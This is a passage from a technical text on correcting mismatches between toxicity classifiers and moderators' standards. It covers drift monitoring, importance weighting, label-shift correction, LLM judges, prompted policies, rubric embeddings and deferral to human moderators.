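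The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the students were white. After recalibration, a score that contained no information about race would give every student a 93% chance of being white. Its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, would be 0.07 for each white student, compared with 0.69 for an uninformative prediction of above-median grades. A score with no information about race would therefore not pass either.

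AUC, which does not depend on how common each group is, supports Coston's concern about the original model. The AUC was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for the bar exam. But the version trained to hide race produced scores that correlated less with race than with any of the acceptable outcomes. The imbalance between groups may explain its failure.

The COMPAS risk score did not pass for race or for being under 25, although it missed the threshold for race only narrowly (p = 0.0255, with 0.025 required). Even a clear pass would show only that the score predicts re-arrest better than it predicts age or race, not that re-arrest is a good measure of crime.

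### Monitoring toxicity over time

A forum's language and members keep changing, so a toxicity classifier needs repeated checks after launch. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of monitors for this purpose. Each monitor compares a new batch of comments with a reference batch, and the system recommends an update if any monitor exceeds its threshold.

They tested it on two shifts. One model learned from older comments in a dataset called Civil Comments and faced comments from 2017. The other learned from Jigsaw's toxic comments and faced DynaHate, which includes posts that people wrote to defeat hate-speech classifiers. The main results were:

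| Monitor | Uses human labels | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between texts | No | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Model's uncertainty | No | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.22 (alarm) |
| Average predicted toxicity | No | +3 points | −0.1 points | +14.1 points (alarm) |
| Share of comments attacking an identity | Yes | +0.5 points | +3.3 points (alarm) | Not available |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | Yes | +0.5 points | +1.2 points (alarm) | +13.1 points (alarm) |

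Text distance alone would not have detected either shift at the chosen threshold. On Civil Comments, only monitors that used human labels raised an alarm, which supports Xin and colleagues' case for watching specific harms. But in live use, those labels would have to come from later reviews or be replaced by weaker signals, which the experiments did not test.

Xin and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, because every batch they tested had a shift. The rate could be high, since the system raises an alarm when any one of its seven thresholds is exceeded. If each threshold independently had a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm at each check, the system would raise one about 30% of the time, or about 16 times a year with weekly checks.

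The threshold for missed toxic comments looks especially low. Suppose the model consistently misses toxic comments amounting to 6.5% of all comments, roughly the reference level for Civil Comments. Two batches of 6,500 comments would then differ by chance by more than half a percentage point in the direction that triggers an alarm about 12% of the time, and two batches of 1,000 would do so about a third of the time. A developer can measure the actual false-alarm rate by running the monitors on random pairs of batches from the same period, then raise the thresholds until false alarms are rare enough to tolerate.

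None of the seven thresholds covers acceptable comments that the model flags. If the forum's moderators started to accept sarcasm, the model would not miss more violations, and its inputs and probabilities would stay the same, so the monitors would not detect the change. Regular audits would detect it, because the share of comments wrongly removed would rise by eight percentage points, and the margin of error for the difference between two random audits of 400 comments is about five points.

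## Correcting a mismatch

Once an audit has shown that the model's verdicts differ from the moderators', the right correction depends on what changed. If only the mix of comments has changed, the developer can adapt the old labels by calculation. If the moderators would give different verdicts on the same comments, the developer needs information about their standard, in the form of new labels, a written rule or some of the moderators' time.

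### Reweighting the training examples

Importance weighting makes the training data resemble the deployment data by counting some examples more than others. Each example gets the weight:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of input x in training and q(x) is its probability in deployment. If comments about games rise from 5% to 30% of all comments, each gaming comment in the training set gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, and every other comment gets 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of gaming comments and 5% of the rest. Its ordinary test error is 5.75%, but its weighted error is 9.5%, which is the error rate the forum should expect in deployment. Training on weighted examples makes errors on gaming comments count more when the model is fitted.

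Developers can rarely calculate p(x) and q(x) for whole texts, so they train a second classifier to tell training comments from live ones. If the two sets are the same size and this classifier gives a comment a probability s of being live, the weight is s / (1 − s). This requires live comments but no labels for them.

The weights make the data less informative. A common measure of the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². For 10,000 training comments, 500 of them about games, the effective sample size is about 4,300.

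Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022), in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, applied the idea to tweets about seven subjects, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. Annotators had labelled the tweets with moral values such as care or betrayal. For each subject, the researchers trained models on the other six and gave more weight to tweets that resembled the target subject. They used s itself as the weight, so a tweet with s = 0.9 counts 1.8 times as much as one with s = 0.5, instead of nine times as much under the formula.

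Weighting raised BERT's F1 on all seven subjects, by 0.5 to 3.6 points and 1.8 on average. An older type of network gained 4.5 points on average. The paper's headline figure of up to 12.1% is larger because it is a relative gain and because the comparison includes weaker models trained only on the target subject. The weighted and unweighted models both used a fifth of the target subject's labelled tweets for tuning, so the experiment does not show how well the method works without new labels.

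The method assumes that tweets with similar language express similar moral values. Huang and colleagues checked whether subjects with similar language also had similar labels and found no significant relation (rank correlation 0.165, p = 0.488), although they call the correlation strong. With only 21 pairs of subjects, the test could easily have missed a moderate relation.

Importance weighting cannot repair wrong labels. If sarcasm is twice as common on the live forum as in the training set, the annotators' wrong labels on sarcastic comments count twice as much. Weighting also cannot help with comments that have no counterpart in training, such as Spanish comments when all the training data are English. Robust training, which prepares a model for a range of possible mixes, did no better than ordinary training in the WhyShift studies.

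### Correcting for a new violation rate

When trolls join the forum and violations become more common, the developer can correct for the label shift if the model's error rates are known. Suppose the model catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable comments. The share it flags is then:

flagged share = 0.80 × true rate + 0.10 × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

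true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If the model flags 24% of posts, the true violation rate is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%.

The developer can then update individual predictions with Bayes' rule, as in the example of the word "genius". If a comment's new probability is above the cut-off, the model should remove it.

The correction assumes that violations and acceptable comments each look the same as before and that the moderators still apply the same standard. If their standard has changed so that the model now catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 15% of acceptable comments, the true violation rate is (0.24 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 12%. The model flags 24% of comments in both cases, so the flag rate alone is not enough to tell which answer is right.

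The same problem arises when a language model judges other models' answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compared five ways to estimate the true share of correct answers. Four of them use a calibration set, in which each case has a verdict from both people and the model. The table applies the five methods to the forum. It assumes that the calibration set is half violations, while the true rate on the live forum is 20%:

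| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Report the model's flags | 24% | 24% |
| Report the rate in the calibration set | 50% | 50% |
| Add the average difference between people and model | 24% + (50% − 45%) | 29% |
| Use the share of flagged and unflagged calibration posts that are violations | 0.24 × 89% + 0.76 × 18% | 35% |
| Correct for the model's error rates | (24% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) | 20% |

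Only the last method gives the right answer, because the model's error rates within each class do not depend on how common violations are. The audit calculation in the previous section used the third method, which was valid there because the audited posts were a random sample of live posts. A developer who kept subtracting the same 12 points after the violation rate changed would get a biased estimate.

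Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations where the judge had the same error rates in both sets. They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration, the correction reduced the bias in all six chatbots' estimated win rates. The 95% confidence intervals were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

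Dividing by the difference between the two rates magnifies random error, so the correction needs a fairly accurate judge. By the paper's formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes must be right at least about 85% of the time to give a more precise estimate than the same number of human verdicts used alone. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the corresponding condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The analysis also assumes that disagreements among people have already been settled, so the developer still has to choose the target.

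### Asking for new labels

If the moderators' standard differs from the annotators', the most direct remedy is to collect the moderators' verdicts. The developer shows them live comments, each in its thread, and asks whether to remove the comment, which is the question the model will have to answer. The developer then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training for a while on these verdicts. This assumes that the verdicts express the target judgment and include enough of the cases where the standards differ.

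Earlier experiments support matching both the labeling question and the annotators to the model's intended use. Balagopalan and colleagues found that models trained on verdicts were more accurate than models trained on factual answers, and Suvarna and colleagues got better results with labels from targeted groups than with labels from outsiders. Both studies compared whole training sets, so they do not show how few new labels would be enough to correct a mismatch.

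The old labels may still be useful. In the experiment with tweets, models trained only on the target subject did worse than unweighted models trained on the other six, for every subject and both types of network. But a single project had labelled all seven collections, so the old labels probably followed much the same standard as the new ones, whereas the old and new labels on the forum conflict over sarcasm.

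Suppose the moderators have time for 500 verdicts. A random sample would contain about 40 sarcastic comments. If a fifth of all comments are contentious, including all the sarcastic ones, the developer can instead draw 250 comments from the contentious group and 250 from the rest, which would give about 100 sarcastic comments.

Even so, adding these 100 to a training set with 800 sarcastic comments labelled as violations would probably change little, since 89% of the sarcastic comments would still have the old label. The developer has to remove or relabel the old examples, or give each new one more than eight times the weight of an old one.

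Disagreement among the original annotators would not have identified these comments as contentious. In the forum example, annotators err at random on 10% of comments by their own standard, so three annotators are not unanimous on 27% of comments, whether sarcastic or not. Their disagreement with the moderators about sarcasm does not affect this rate. The developer therefore needs a small audit to find out which subjects are in dispute before spending the rest of the budget. Some of the audited comments should be kept out of training and used to test the corrected model.

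### Moving the threshold

A simpler correction works when the moderators differ from the annotators only in being stricter or more lenient. The model gives each comment a score, and the forum removes those above a threshold. Without changing the model, the developer tries several thresholds on audited comments and keeps the one that produces the fewest or least harmful errors. A few hundred verdicts are usually enough to choose a threshold.

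This works only if the new standard ranks comments in the same order as the old one. Suppose the annotators' labels produced these scores:

| Type of comment | Number | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Severe insults | 1,200 | 0.95 |
| Sarcasm | 800 | 0.85 |
| Mild insults | 800 | 0.75 |
| Everything else | 7,200 | 0.10 |

If the moderators want to remove only severe insults, a threshold of 0.9 gives a perfect result. But no threshold removes both kinds of insult and keeps sarcasm. A threshold of 0.5 wrongly removes 800 sarcastic comments, one of 0.9 misses 800 mild insults, and one of 0.8 makes both errors. The best accuracy for this goal is 92%, the same as without any correction.

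This failure barely shows in the overall AUC, which is 0.96 against the moderators' verdicts because the model ranks nearly all violations above the 7,200 harmless comments. To find it, the developer would have to check the ranking among the disputed comments, where the model scores every sarcastic comment above every mild insult.

Threshold adjustment suits the difference between factual and normative labels if the benefit-of-the-doubt explanation is right. Annotators who report a violation only when they are 75% sure, instead of 50%, may still rank the dogs or skirts in the same order. The order may change if annotators consider the purpose of a rule, since they might excuse a few fried onions but not a sugary meal.

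### Putting the rule in the prompt

A developer can give a language model the forum's rule along with each comment. The rule is then part of the input, so a change of rule becomes a covariate shift and, in principle, requires no new training. The developer can also describe the setting or supply past decisions as examples, much as Sun and colleagues gave a reward model examples of a group's choices. This approach assumes that the model applies the rule and interprets it as the moderators do.

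Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested whether definitions or examples in a prompt correct a model's errors. They used nine language models released between 2023 and 2025 and five toxicity datasets, each with its own definition. The models first classified comments given only the name of the task. Adding the dataset's definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across several kinds of prompt with definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of their original errors, including 52% of those made with moderate confidence but only 21% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

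Correcting a third of the errors would have raised accuracy by about seven points if the models had kept all their correct answers. The actual gain was less than two points, so the added instructions also turned many right answers into wrong ones. Some of the remaining errors may have been mistakes in the datasets' labels.

The researchers also gave the models definitions from other datasets. The share of comments flagged was 25 percentage points higher with the definition that raised it most than with the one that lowered it most. But the average AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.849 with the wrong definitions and 0.864 with the right one. The definitions therefore seem to have changed how many comments the models flagged much more than how they ranked them. If so, rewording a rule may often achieve little more than moving a threshold. The models' average stated confidence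 stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, so a developer could not rely on it to detect a wrong one.

Casanova and colleagues suggest choosing a model whose notion of toxicity is close to the policy's. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset (partial correlation 0.41). This check requires no labels, but an audit is more direct if the moderators are available.

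*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. It tested how 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, judged the safety of users' requests under different policies. Under one policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information on sensitive subjects was unsafe. On 779 requests in four languages, these policies should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5%.

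The models could mostly follow an unfamiliar rule when it did not conflict with their training. When the policy declared only ball sports unsafe, most models classified every test item correctly. The Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya, however, misjudged 15% to 45% of items that were dangerous by ordinary standards but unrelated to sport. Renaming the classes "1" and "2" and removing all mention of safety more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed under the two revised policies. Alloula and colleagues conclude that the models understood the policies but that training had given them a fixed idea of what is unsafe. A forum's developer could likewise try leaving words such as "toxic" out of the prompt.

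*GMP*, a benchmark introduced by Dong, She and colleagues (2026), tests whether moderation models adapt to the setting, using 2,000 texts and four sets of rules. The rules for shopping reviews ban all insults, while those for a video game tournament's chat ban insults about gender but allow most others. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 on the shopping rules and 0.51 on the chat rules, so about half of the chat messages it flagged were acceptable. The researchers suggest that the model flagged messages for containing offensive words, even when the rules allowed those words.

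Part of the difference may arise simply because the chat rules ban less. By the benchmark's counts, they ban at most about a quarter of the texts, while the review rules ban all general insults, which alone appear in 30%. A model that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 15% of acceptable texts has a precision of 0.78 when 40% of texts are violations, but only 0.57 when 20% are. The drop in precision is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 followed the chat rules less well. Giving models two worked examples raised the average F1 across six models by 0.03. Most of the benchmark's labels came from three language models, and people settled the cases where all three disagreed.

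*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), tested the most recent models on posts from the social network Bluesky. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on randomly chosen posts and GPT-5.6 reached 0.41, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules, so these scores are imprecise. Gemini found about 18 of the 27 and Bluesky's system about three. The researchers labelled the posts themselves and may have read the policy differently from Bluesky's moderators.

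Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged, bringing it closer to the share people flagged. Gemini did about as well when given Bluesky's past decisions as examples (F1 of 0.59), but at almost three times the cost. Llama Guard, a model trained to apply its own safety categories, scored 0.14 with those categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built on scored 0.44, so training a model thoroughly on one standard may make it harder to adapt to another. Majumdar and colleagues did not test what happens when a policy changes.

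Some systems are designed for such changes. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) accepts custom policies, and its F1 on five scenarios ranged from 0.72 to 1.00. Letting it reason first raised the score for a video game from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered it for a film project from 0.86 to 0.73. *Case as Judge* (2026) has a model compare each post with stored precedents. When the policy changes, the operator relabels the precedents without changing the model. This avoids the sensitivity to wording, but someone still has to judge the precedents under the new policy.

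### Replacing raw text with criteria

When labels are biased against a group, a developer who cannot get better labels can limit what the model learns from them. Isley and colleagues propose rubric embeddings for this. For university admissions, they used hundreds of criteria covering areas such as coursework, grades, work experience and letters of recommendation. A language model scored each application on every criterion, and a second model learned to predict the admissions officers' ratings from these scores alone.

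This can help because, by their formula, a model reproduces a bias only to the extent that its inputs reveal group membership. Ordinary text embeddings passed on 91% of the bias. If a rubric passed on only 10%, the model would reproduce 0.2 points of a two-point advantage for men.

Two simpler remedies have drawbacks. Deleting names and pronouns can leave other clues to an applicant's gender. Removing everything in the embeddings that correlates with gender equalises men's and women's average predicted scores, which can penalise qualified applicants if the groups really differ. Isley and colleagues report that rubric embeddings reduced disparities between groups and also selected better-qualified applicants. Using rubric embeddings is similar to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' removal of past costs from a health-care model, with experts deciding what to keep.

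The method assumes that the criteria cover what matters and reveal little about group membership. It also assumes that the annotators are biased against groups of people but not about the criteria themselves. On the forum, a rubric might ask whether a comment contains an insult, threatens someone or uses sarcasm. Using it could stop the model from learning the annotators' prejudice against younger members' slang. But if the annotators consider sarcasm disrespectful, the model will learn to remove sarcastic comments because sarcasm is one of the criteria. The developer could delete that criterion, but that means deciding by hand that sarcasm does not matter.

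### Handing cases to people

A model does not have to decide every case. In learning to defer, a system learns both to classify inputs and to choose which ones to pass to an expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, start from a standard rule. The system defers when:

P(expert is right about x) ≥ P(the model's most likely label for x is right)

If the model gives its label for a comment a 70% probability and a moderator would be right 90% of the time, the moderator should decide. Training the system requires examples with both a correct label and the moderator's answer, so that it can learn where the model and the moderator each make mistakes.

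Most such systems assume that an expert's accuracy is constant. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. Their system also considers whether the expert's recent answers were right, and defers less when the expert seems to be tiring. On photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than a system that ignored time. The experts were simulated, and for hate speech the changes in their accuracy were invented.

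In these experiments, the experts drifted while the correct labels stayed fixed. On the forum, the moderators' standard may change too. If they started to accept sarcasm while the system still checked their answers against old labels, it would wrongly count their new verdicts as mistakes, lower its estimate of their reliability and send them fewer sarcastic comments.

If the moderators' current verdicts define the target, they are right by definition, so the rule implies deferring every comment to them. But their time is limited. Suppose they can read 800 of every 10,000 comments, and the model is wrong about the 800 sarcastic ones. Sending them a random 800 would raise accuracy from 92% to 92.6%, while sending them the sarcastic ones would raise it to 100%. Selecting the comments with the lowest model confidence would not find these, because a model trained on the strict labels can predict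 with high confidence that sarcasm breaks the moderation rule. The developer has to use the audit's findings to select them by subject.

Deferred cases also provide new labels for fine-tuning. But these labels cover only the comments the system deferred, so the developer still needs verdicts on a random sample of the rest.

### Matching the method to the mismatch

The table lists the main use of each method and the situation in which it fails:

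| Mismatch | Method | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of comments has changed | Importance weighting | The old labels are wrong, or some live comments have no counterpart in training |
| Violations have become more or less common | Label-shift correction | The model's error rates have changed |
| The standard is stricter or more lenient | Moving the threshold | The new standard ranks comments differently |
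| The standard ranks comments differently | New labels and fine-tuning | Old labels outweigh the new ones, or the new ones miss the disputed cases |
| The rule varies between forums or changes often | Rule in the prompt | The rule conflicts with what the model learned in training |
| The labels are biased against a group | Rubric embeddings | The criteria reveal the group, or the annotators misjudge the criteria themselves |
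| The model is unreliable on cases that people can identify | Deferring to people | There are too many cases, or the system checks people against an outdated standard |

When several mismatches occur together, the order of the corrections matters. If gaming comments have become more common and the moderators have also changed their minds about sarcasm, the developer should replace the sarcasm labels before calculating any weights. The error rates in the label-shift formula must also come from verdicts under the current standard.
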